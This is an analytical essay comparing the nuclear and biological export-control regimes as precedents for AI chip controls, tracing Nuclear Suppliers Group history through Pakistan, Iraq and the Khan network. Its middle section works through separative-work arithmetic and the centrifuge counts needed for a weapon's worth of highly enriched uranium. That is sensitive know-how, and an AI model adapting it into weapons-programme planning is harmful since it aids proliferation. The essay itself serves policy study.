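# Why supplier regimes worked better for nuclear materials than for biology, and what this implies for AI chips

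## What a supplier regime does and how to judge one

A supplier regime is an informal agreement among exporting states to apply common lists and conditions to sensitive exports. The rationale is that a state that wants a weapon but cannot make every part of it has to buy abroad, and the sellers can refuse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975 and now has 48 member governments, covers reactors, nuclear material and the equipment for making it. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, has 43 members (42 countries and the European Union) and covers goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the specialised chips that train AI models, and some advocates of such controls cite the nuclear regime as a precedent.

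The nuclear and biological regimes work in nearly the same way. Members agree on a list, license exports of whatever is on it, and tell each other when they refuse a sale. Yet the nuclear regime has the stronger reputation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits nuclear controls as a whole, including export controls, with contributing to a low rate of proliferation. The secretariat of the Australia Group, in a chapter published by the World Trade Organization, claims less for its own work, saying that licensing has raised costs for would-be proliferators and made companies more alert to the risk of helping them. The first assessment is a remark in a paper about AI and the second is a self-assessment, so the gap in reputation justifies only a closer look. If the results do differ, the explanation probably lies in the goods,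 the buyers or the sellers, since the regimes themselves are so similar.

### One licence, step by step

Take a machine tool precise enough to appear on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use items, meaning goods and technologies with both ordinary civil uses and weapons uses. An American manufacturer has an order for one from an engineering firm abroad. (Every member has its own procedure; the American one is public and detailed.)

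The manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. According to the National Law Review, a typical application includes a technical description of the item, the names, addresses and ownership of the buyer and end-user, and a specific statement of how the end-user will use it, with contracts and data sheets attached. Some of these requirements come from the regime. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), a supplier should obtain a statement from the end-user of the item's uses and locations, and an assurance that neither the machine nor any replica of it will be used for a nuclear explosive or for fuel-cycle activity outside safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that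 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material.

Under BIS's *Part 750*, the section of the US regulations on processing licences, officials then have nine days to check the paperwork and either decide the case or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and any that doesn't give a recommendation with reasons by then is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting time spent on certain checks abroad and on consultations with other governments.

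Officials have to decide whether the sale makes sense. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists factors for its members to weigh: whether the machine suits the stated use and the stated use suits the buyer, whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing or diversion, whether anyone has refused the buyer before, and whether the receiving state could stop a resale. A small importer with no workshop that orders a machine built to aerospace tolerances would give officials reason to doubt the stated use. BIS can investigate with a pre-licence check, which establishes who the recipient is and whether the application describes the deal truthfully. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, officials take that into account. They can also verify after shipment that the machine is where it should be.

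If the decision is to refuse, BIS must notify the manufacturer within five days, giving the legal basis, as much of the reasoning as security allows, and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The manufacturer has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the manufacturer then has another 45 days to appeal.

The steps so far all happen inside one country, so the engineering firm could send the same order to a German or Japanese maker. The notice to other members is meant to prevent this. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have notified each other when they refuse a dual-use export and have undertaken not to approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) contain the same duty, called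 a "no undercut" policy. It covers exports "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee. It lasts until the refusal expires or the refusing government withdraws it. *Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* (2020), a presentation, describes the aim as stopping proliferators from "shopping around".

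The rule requires only consultation, so the second government can listen to the reasons and license the sale anyway. Still, refusals add up against a buyer and even its country. In an amendment to the nuclear guidelines reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), suppliers agreed to show particular restraint over the most sensitive nuclear exports to any state that is home to entities refused by more than one member.

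A slightly less precise machine might fall outside the list. To cover such cases, both groups have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or is told that they may be used in a weapons programme.

All of this depends on the quality of the national office doing the work. *Export Controls* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information about applications, which sat in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials in those departments also complained that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without asking them (BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with standard terms). The side of BIS that reviews licences had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while BIS says its workload grew significantly. A common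 list does not even out such differences between the 48 governments, each of which runs its own version of this procedure.

### Neither a treaty nor an inspectorate

Under Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, each party undertakes not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making or processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Unlike the treaty, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not law. According to *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's official description of itself, members commit themselves to apply the guidelines through their own legislation, and each decides its own licence applications. The group works by consensus and has no formal secretariat or general budget. It also has no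 formal means of enforcing compliance, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, points out in *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

An older body, the Zangger Committee, shows that a supplier regime can operate with little legal formality. Its members came together in 1971 to agree on what Article III.2 required them to control. According to a document reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), they adopted their conclusions by exchanging notes, which amounted to unilateral declarations that each would act through its own export law.

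A treaty can also bind the buyer. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, whereas buyers under a supplier regime give only the assurances attached to a particular purchase.

Export officials judge a sale mostly before it happens and largely on paper, while inspectors go to the buyer's territory afterwards and count what is there. The nuclear regime links licensing to inspection through its trigger list, which names the nuclear items whose export requires safeguards in the receiving state. Since 1992, members have also made significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons conditional on full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in the country, not only what it imported. An official licensing reactor parts can therefore rely on a later inspection. The Australia Group's guidelines contain no comparable condition, and its members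 rely on end-user certificates, the receiving state's own export controls and promises about resale. This complicates any comparison of the two regimes, because inspectors deserve some of the credit given to nuclear suppliers.

### The goods

The lists differ far more in what they cover than in how they work. Nuclear controls centre on fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. States can produce it either by enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium for reactor fuel or weapons, or by reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A state with neither process and no outside source of the material cannot build a nuclear weapon, whatever else it has bought.

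In biology, the lists include human, animal and plant pathogens, along with certain toxins and dual-use equipment. Hospitals, vaccine makers and research laboratories have ordinary reasons to want many of these items.

AI chips are high-end processors made for data centres and AI work. They supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. During training, a model learns from very large amounts of data, which takes more computation than any other part of development. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. A control on chips therefore applies to the means of making a model but not to the finished model.

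### Five tests

Sastry and colleagues asked why a government might govern AI through compute rather than through data, algorithms or skilled people. They identified four properties of compute that can also be used to assess uranium or a microbe.

Detectability is whether an outsider can tell that someone has the item, or is using it, on a scale that matters. Compute is relatively detectable because it is bulky and uses a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. They acknowledge that a data centre could be hidden underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

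Excludability is whether the holder of a resource can keep others from using it. A chip's owner can disconnect a user, and computing power that one user is consuming is unavailable to others. A published algorithm has neither limit, since copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them. Quantifiability is whether officials can measure a resource well enough to set a threshold and check it. They can count chips and grade them by operations per second, memory and bandwidth, but talent has no comparable unit.

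Supply is concentrated when there are few producers, which means fewer governments have to cooperate. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Concentration is also the property most likely to change, because high prices and export bans give outsiders a reason to start producing.

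The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. A trained model rates high only for concentration of supply, and low for detectability and quantifiability. These ratings come from people arguing for using compute to govern AI, and they used the four properties to explain why compute is governable, not why one historical regime did better than another. Applying the properties to nuclear materials and pathogens therefore also tests whether they can explain that difference.

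A supplier regime also depends on whether the suppliers agree on whom to refuse. Even a good that is conspicuous, countable and made in only three countries will reach a buyer if one of the three sees that buyer as a customer rather than a threat. The licensing procedure leaves plenty of room for such disagreement, because most of the factors that officials weigh are matters of opinion, and the Australia Group's guidelines leave the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgment". Nuclear suppliers can partly avoid this problem because it is a matter of record whether a state has accepted full-scope safeguards, and suppliers who disagree about the state's intentions can still agree about that. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that almost all refusals by its members have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

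### What "worked" can mean

At most, a supplier regime can prevent a weapon, which means that a state wanted one and went without because the sellers refused. It can also delay a programme, or make it more expensive by pushing the buyer towards middlemen, inferior parts and manufacture at home. Finally, it can expose a programme, because governments learn who is trying to buy what from applications, strange orders and refusal notices.

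Each of these requires different evidence. Prevention is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing what a government would have done if the goods had been on sale. Delay and cost are easier to establish in principle, but doing so requires a programme's internal records, which outsiders seldom see until the programme has ended. Evidence of exposure tends to be found in intelligence files and sometimes in court. The Australia Group's secretariat claims that the regime adds cost and makes trade more visible, but it offers no figures for either.

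The number of states with nuclear weapons is a poor measure of how well a supplier regime works. The number is small, but most states may never have wanted the weapons, and those that did also faced treaties, alliances and inspectors. Iraq looks like a success because it was a party to the NPT and never built a bomb. Yet by the early 1990s, as NTI recounts, it had become clear that the export controls then in force had not stopped Iraq from pursuing a secret weapons programme, much of it based on dual-use goods that were on no list. North Korea counts as a failure, but the count does not measure how long suppliers' refusals delayed its programme or how much money they cost it. States with biological weapons are hard even to count, because a state can hold such weapons without conducting anything as public as a nuclear test.

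Refusals are no better as a measure of a regime's success. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that few NPT parties have ever been refused a listed item, and the Australia Group's 2020 presentation describes very low refusal rates for most countries. Refusals could be rare because the controls deterred bad buyers from applying, or because those buyers found another way to get the goods.

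## 1945 to 1991: nuclear suppliers agree a control list

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *Physics Today* (2008). A state that chooses enrichment over reprocessing has to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is about 1% heavier, so an enrichment plant has to sort atoms by that small difference in weight.

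The modern machine for enriching uranium is the gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, and the machine draws off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. A single centrifuge processes too little gas and enriches it too slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade.

### How much enrichment a weapon takes

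The effort of enrichment is counted in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, known as tails. The separative work is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and the feed. V is a function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived to put a value on uranium at a given concentration:

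V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

Take a state that wants 25 kg of uranium at 90%, a common rough figure for one simple weapon. It starts from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the tails. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out somewhere, so each kilogram of product needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed, and 217 kg of that ends up as tails. The function V gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplied by the masses, this makes 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU per kilogram. The full 25 kg takes about 4,800 SWU and 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium. (A state short of uranium could run the tails down to 0.2%. It would then need only 4.4 tonnes, but 18% more work.)

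The number of centrifuges a state needs depends on how much each one can enrich. Urenco, the enrichment company that British, Dutch and German partners founded in 1971, began with centrifuges that managed 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 its best were approaching 100, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. To enrich the 25 kg within a year, a state needs about 4,800 centrifuges at 1 SWU each, or about 48 at 100 SWU. A beginner therefore needs thousands of rotors, bearings and power supplies, and must place large, unusual orders abroad unless it can make them all itself. A state that already has the best designs and the skill to build them needs to buy much less.

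The formula also explains why civil enrichment plants are a worry. Of the 193 SWU, about 139 go into raising natural uranium to 3.5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, so a state with a stock of fuel-grade uranium has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. According to Physics Today, a centrifuge plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead make enough material for dozens of weapons a year. Such a plant is also hard to detect because it uses only about 160 watts per square metre, much like a food-service building, whereas older gaseous diffusion plants used some 10,000.

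### From international ownership to a trade in reactors

Governments first considered a much more ambitious plan than a supplier regime. In 1946, the United States proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. No country would then have had its own fissile material plant, so none could have sold one. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on existing weapons first, all of which were American, and the talks ended without agreement.

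For the next few years, the United States kept its nuclear technology secret. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, it declassified much of the information, and a civil export trade developed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British government files, describes one of the first big transfers, a research reactor that Canada supplied to India. The reactor came without safeguards, partly because the two countries had agreed on the deal before the IAEA existed. The United States supplied heavy water, which India used in its nuclear programme.

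When India sought a power reactor as well, the United States called together the main Western sellers. This Western Suppliers Group helped its members understand the problem but produced no common controls, because France insisted on deciding exports case by case.

The NPT gave suppliers a legal reason to coordinate, and by 1972 the Zangger Committee had agreed on a list of nuclear items. It did not publish the list until August 1974 because the Soviet Union was slow to take part (Sarkar 2019, *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*). The treaty mentions material and equipment but not technology, meaning designs and know-how, so the committee left technology off the list. France had refused to sign the treaty and did not join the committee.

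American officials knew about these gaps before they caused any embarrassment. A government report of March 1974, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), found the committee's membership and scope too limited and proposed talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The officials who wrote it feared that members might disregard the list if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards, according to *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a National Security Archive collection of US government papers.

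On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". McGoldrick writes in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that India had exploited ambiguous wording in its agreements with Canada and the United States. In June, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy".

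### Seven governments in London

Kissinger wanted tighter controls, but he didn't want the United States to impose them alone, "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017), these seven countries were nearly all of those with the technical and industrial capacity at the time to build nuclear weapons from scratch.

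Washington's invitation, as Stewart reproduces it, suggested five points for discussion:

- Suppliers would cooperate with states without nuclear weapons only under agreements on peaceful use.
- IAEA safeguards would cover whatever they supplied, including nuclear material that the buyer later produced with it.
- They would show special restraint over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing plants.
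- Buyers would have to protect the goods physically.
- Stricter conditions might apply to sensitive exports to unstable regions.

For talks with Moscow, American officials prepared a version that also ruled out "peaceful" nuclear explosives for states without nuclear weapons (*Memorandum to the Secretary of State*, 1974, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

The plan depended on France because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats feared looking like members of a cartel of nuclear "haves", or being isolated in the talks and pressed to change their policy. Kissinger's advisers thought France could be persuaded because more nuclear powers would dilute its status, it had invested in enrichment, and it depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. In April 1975, Kissinger assured the French foreign minister in writing that the group would decide only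 by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. The group first met in London a few days later, on 25 April.

Those assurances brought France into the talks, but they also meant that the group could agree only on what France would accept. French officials predicted a lowest-common-denominator agreement, and George Vest, the State Department official in charge of the talks, replied that this was in the nature of such exercises.

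Even so, the seven had guidelines by November 1975. Buyers had to promise not to use their imports for a nuclear explosive, to guard them, and to get consent before passing them on. An imported enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's approval. Suppliers would exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology and consult each other on sensitive cases. The two-page trigger list built on the Zangger Committee's list but added technology, including the know-how to run a centrifuge plant.

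Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements between suppliers and buyers, but that they could not stop a country from developing its own capability. The guidelines applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons, and one of Britain's stated aims was to keep them from affecting its own position as a nuclear power.

### Why France refused full-scope safeguards

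Under the 1975 guidelines, safeguards applied to what a country had imported and to what it made with those imports. A country could run an imported reactor under inspection and a home-built one beside it without inspection. Suppliers could have closed this gap by requiring full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale.

Canada pressed hardest to make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. Before the third meeting, in September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven governments were in favour and that two more would go along if France did. France regarded the demand as a way of imposing the NPT's obligations on countries that had chosen not to join. It had refused to sign the treaty itself, considering it discriminatory, and so could hardly require its buyers to accept those obligations. French officials were also wary of creating a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee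 through which Western allies restricted exports to the communist bloc.

Britain and France looked for alternatives to the Canadian proposal. Britain explored a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards too, so that inspection would gradually spread through a country's nuclear industry. American officials expected the French to dislike this almost as much once they saw what it implied. The French had a milder version, which put safeguards on any material produced in an exported plant, and argued that it would achieve practically the same result. But it would not have covered a plant that the buyer built itself and supplied with its own uranium. Kissinger had worked for months to bring France in, and he declined to side with Canada. The group settled for safeguards on exports, and France agreed only to consider the wider rule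 in future.

Stewart attributes the failure mainly to France, but the American papers suggest that West Germany also played a part. When President Carter's officials lobbied for full-scope safeguards in 1977, they found that both France and West Germany were opposed. The West German government may have been content to let France take the blame.

By then, the group had grown to 15, with most of the newcomers coming from Western Europe and the Soviet bloc. The members considered inviting Australia, which had uranium to sell, but decided that they would then also have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The members had meant to keep their work secret, but press leaks and suspicion among developing countries made secrecy awkward, and exporters needed to know the rules. The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978.

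### The superpowers as partners

The United States and the Soviet Union clashed surprisingly little in the group, as both had seen their nuclear assistance to other countries backfire. Moscow had helped China's nuclear programme from 1955 but, alarmed by Mao's ambitions, ended the cooperation in 1961. China tested a bomb three years later. Washington drew a similar lesson from India's test, as NTI points out. In London, the Soviet delegation regularly sided with the governments that wanted strict controls.

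Moscow and Washington also had allies to watch. According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, these included East Germany, Cuba and North Korea for Moscow, and West Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea for Washington. A common rule probably made it easier for each to refuse its allies. American and Soviet officials turned to each other for support so often that other countries complained of "superpower collusion", according to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*.

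The cooperation sometimes had practical results. Both governments pursued a West German exporter who was re-exporting Soviet heavy water to Pakistan and India under false end-user declarations. Moscow then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who had been shipping heavy water in lots just under 1,000 kg, the amount at which the guidelines applied.

*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* goes further and argues that East-West rivalry never threatened the group's effectiveness during the Cold War. This slightly overstates the case. The members did not meet between 1978 and 1991, so politics had little to disrupt. Politics also played some part. In March 1977, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, warned him against enlarging the group because the Soviet Union would be able to see Western suppliers' dealings with their customers.

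### The French and West German plants

While the seven suppliers were negotiating, two of them were pursuing the kind of sales the guidelines were meant to restrain. France was offering reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and West Germany was about to sell Brazil an entire nuclear fuel cycle.

France and West Germany had commercial reasons to export nuclear technology. The 1973 oil shock had made nuclear power attractive to developing countries just as the French market was becoming saturated and German demand was falling. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, according to figures Sarkar cites, France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% to 18%, and West Germany's from 7.5% to 20%. US policy had also encouraged their exports. In July 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission suspended new long-term contracts for enriching uranium,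 which made the United States look like an unreliable source of fuel and gave other countries a reason to develop their own fuel technology.

#### France

President Giscard d'Estaing worried more about proliferation than his predecessors had, but he depended on Gaullist allies who wanted the exports, and the French atomic energy commission wanted them too. He decided that France would not cancel its contracts, but would not object if the United States persuaded the buyers to pull out. That way the government owed French industry no compensation, and nobody could accuse it of giving in to American pressure.

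This approach worked with South Korea, which cancelled its order for a French plant in January 1976. France took the same position on Taiwan, which never received a plant either.

Pakistan kept its deal for longer. It signed the contract in December 1974, according to Sarkar, and in March 1976 it agreed on safeguards for the plant with France and the IAEA. Kissinger travelled to both countries that August to argue against the sale. An Indian diplomat in Washington thought that Kissinger's publicity made it harder for Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to back down, because giving up the plant would look like surrender. But in France, the Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac, resigned that August, and Giscard set up a council to supervise nuclear exports. In December, France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants. According to Stewart, it told Pakistan in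 March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale.

Washington had also been offering France favours. In 1975, an American company, Control Data, applied for a licence to sell France an advanced supercomputer, the CYBER 76, for the French nuclear weapons programme. US policy forbade such sales, but Kissinger recommended an exception, telling President Ford in May 1976 that it could help to win French cooperation in tightening controls on reprocessing exports.

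#### West Germany

The United States had less to offer West Germany, and the German nuclear industry involved many companies and ministries, while France had a few state-controlled firms. The State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy* records an American request to delay any deal involving enrichment or reprocessing plants until the suppliers could confer. In March 1975, the German ambassador replied that West Germany had negotiated the best terms it could get from Brazil and doubted that the suppliers would ever agree on a common policy.

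West Germany and Brazil signed their nuclear agreement on 27 June 1975, two months after the first London meeting and weeks after West Germany ratified the NPT. Brazil would get eight nuclear power plants over 15 years and the technology for the full uranium cycle, for about 12 billion Deutschmarks (Bandarra 2021, *From Bonn with love*). For enrichment, it would get the jet nozzle, an experimental German process. The agreement also provided for a reprocessing plant, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

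Brazil had looked elsewhere first. The American embassy reported in the State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* that the United States had refused to sell its own proven enrichment technology, and that Brazilian officials complained that it would not firmly guarantee fuel supplies either. (The embassy suspected that some of them exaggerated this because they already favoured the Germans.)

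The deal survived American pressure but mostly failed. Harald Ebner, a Green member of the German parliament who opposes nuclear power, told the broadcaster DW that six of the eight power plants never got past the planning stage. Of the other two, Angra-2 reached the grid in 2000 after 24 years of construction, and Angra-3 was still unfinished. Stiel and Zuchold report in the German weekly *Jungle World* that the jet nozzle proved too expensive and inefficient, and that Brazil's military ran a secret parallel programme to obtain a bomb.

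Brazil is therefore poor evidence for the power of the guidelines, which did not apply to contracts already signed. The French cases are better evidence for American pressure on buyers than for anything agreed in London. Ludlow (2020), in *Article Review 942*, reads Sarkar's account as showing that Washington ultimately managed to limit both countries' exports, whereas Sarkar herself describes partial success. The effort did have a lasting effect. McGoldrick, writing more than three decades later, says that since the 1970s no member of the group had transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country without such plants. Whole plants largely disappeared from the market, and a government that wanted one now had to assemble it from parts.

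### The years without meetings

The group stopped meeting just as this was happening. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about reprocessing, and his officials thought they would get further in a forum that included the buyers. They launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large study of whether different fuels and reactors could reduce the risk of proliferation. It found no technical fix. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that this had sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards.

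France was happy to stop, saying that further meetings would antagonise developing countries. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union all wanted to continue. But after September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group produced a list of specially designed nuclear items and very little else. Each government set its own conditions for selling them. The United States made full-scope safeguards a legal requirement in 1978, but most members did not follow, and Argentina and Brazil gave their contracts to suppliers with weaker conditions. The group had no arrangement for sharing news of suspicious orders and no agreement on dual-use goods, which officials at the time called "grey area" items. A British official said in 1979 that treating every such export as if it were meant for a bomb would badly hurt British industry, but that accepting any reasonable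 explanation risked diversion.

#### Pakistan

Pakistan took advantage of this. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, gained access to secret centrifuge designs in 1974. He returned home in 1975 with the designs, knowing which European firms made the parts, and later sold the technology to other countries. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment because the United States was pressing suppliers not to help it with reprocessing. If so, stopping the French plant pushed Pakistan towards goods that were harder to control.

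The centrifuges whose designs Khan saw could each produce an estimated 2 to 5 SWU a year, so enriching enough uranium for one weapon in a year would take about 1,000 to 2,400 of them. Pakistan's agents bought components across Europe, mostly ordinary industrial goods rather than the specially designed nuclear items that the trigger list covered.

The best-documented purchase is of inverters, which supply electric motors with current at a chosen frequency. Lifts and much factory machinery use them, but centrifuges need a less common kind that runs at a very high frequency. Britain had information as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy some, and concluded that Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant.

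Britain did not decide on an export control until October 1978. Even then, an official in its Department of Trade wrote that he was only acquiescing. He doubted that the control would work and worried about its effect on non-nuclear trade. Britain then contacted other countries one by one, starting with the five it believed made inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland), followed by six that might be able to make them. It did not contact a third set of countries, which included the Soviet Union, a member of the suppliers group. British officials feared that Moscow would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer.

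By Stewart's dates, Pakistan had working centrifuges in 1978, the year Britain decided to control the inverters. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, before 1992, Western intelligence agencies estimated Pakistan's enrichment capacity at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU. If that is a yearly figure, it is enough to produce two or three lots of 25 kg a year from natural uranium.

Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become a key forum for controlling dual-use goods, even without agreement on full-scope safeguards. This seems plausible, but meetings alone might not have achieved much. Any decision would have needed everyone's consent, France preferred informal approaches, and Britain's own Department of Trade was reluctant to restrict exporters even though the government knew what Pakistan was doing. Still, a standing group would have spared Britain from approaching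 each government separately. When Britain did try a multilateral route in 1981, it proposed controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. The committee's mandate covered only items specially designed for nuclear use, so the resulting measures were limited.

#### Iraq

Iraq sought help in much the same places. Its centrifuge programme began in the early 1980s according to Nuclear Engineering International, or in 1987 according to Physics Today, and made little progress until it got German help. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm that had worked with Urenco, gave Iraq blueprints and know-how for an early centrifuge, along with nearly complete drawings of a much more advanced one. European and other industrial companies supplied dual-use goods that most governments did not control. Iraq tested a modified version of the early centrifuge shortly before the Gulf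 War of January 1991.

Iraq was still a long way from having a useful plant. It planned to have 500 of the early centrifuges running by 1996. At 1 to 2 SWU a year each, they would have needed roughly five to ten years to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, though much less if Iraq had been able to start with partly enriched uranium. Western intelligence agencies had followed Iraq's buyers around Europe during the 1980s and suspected that it was making progress on centrifuges. They learned the full scope of the programme only after the war, when the UN Security Council sent in inspectors.

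## 1991 to 2026: repairs to the nuclear regime and evidence of its effect

*Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, published by exportcontrols.info, reports that Iraq bought a stake in H+H Metalform in 1987 and that the firm, one of several German suppliers, went on to provide equipment, components and on-site experts for Iraq's centrifuge and missile programmes. H+H specialised in flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled parts. The trigger list did not cover these machines because ordinary manufacturers also use them, and the list included only items specially designed for nuclear use.

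Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted full-scope safeguards. IAEA inspectors checked the material that Iraq declared, but its secret programme used material and equipment that it did not declare. The programme's discovery by UN inspectors in 1991 showed that both the exporters and the IAEA had missed a great deal.

### The suppliers meet again

The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in The Hague in March 1991, its first full meeting since 1977. Stewart gives the discovery in Iraq most of the credit. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later objected that governments had known about the problem well before then and the Gulf War mainly prompted them to agree quickly.

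Other obstacles had also gone. As the Cold War ended, CoCom was removing some nuclear-related goods from its list, which would have left those goods without any common control. France decided in 1991 to join the NPT and did so in August 1992, which removed its main reason for opposing full-scope safeguards. By March 1991, French officials were already indicating that they were ready to move forward on such safeguards. Moscow's representative in Vienna had suggested bringing in major customers such as India instead of reviving the old group, but his government welcomed the revival.

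The working group met four times in nine months, and its members adopted a dual-use list with its own guidelines in Warsaw in April 1992. The list includes flow-forming machines and the high-frequency inverters that Britain had tried to control in 1978, one government at a time. Members also agreed to meet at least once a year and to notify each other of refusals. The notices circulated so slowly at first that members decided to computerise them. The nuclear powers again looked after their own interests. Britain's Ministry of Defence worried that the new controls would make it harder to buy items for the country's weapons programme.

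At the same meeting, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. Most already had a similar policy, though British officials noted that the terms varied and implementation had been patchy. With France in the NPT, every member was a party to the treaty, so the rule did not reduce trade among them.

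The full-scope condition would not have stopped Iraq, which had accepted full-scope safeguards and cheated. The responses to Iraq were the dual-use list and the additional protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 to give its inspectors more information and access to more places. The full-scope condition mattered for countries that had stayed outside the NPT and ran nuclear plants without inspection. After Argentina, Brazil and South Africa opened their programmes to inspection in the early 1990s, that left India, Pakistan and Israel. Members soon disagreed over supplying even these countries, and by 1994 some were complaining that Russia was providing India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant.

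On enrichment and reprocessing technology, the group could not get beyond its policy of restraint from the 1970s.

### Khan's customers

Pakistan had never joined the group, so the new rules did not bind it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built its enrichment programme from European designs and parts, was by then selling the technology to other countries. In 1987 his associates sold Iran drawings and components for an early centrifuge. North Korea received centrifuges and know-how in the 1990s. Libya's order, which began in 1997, was the largest. It was for an entire enrichment plant with about 10,000 more advanced centrifuges.

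Khan's network was only partly outside the regime. A trading company in Dubai arranged shipments and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and neither country belonged to the group. But Khan also used businessmen and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, which were all members by 2000. A licensing officer in one of those countries would have seen at most an order for motors or pipework going to a trader in the Gulf.

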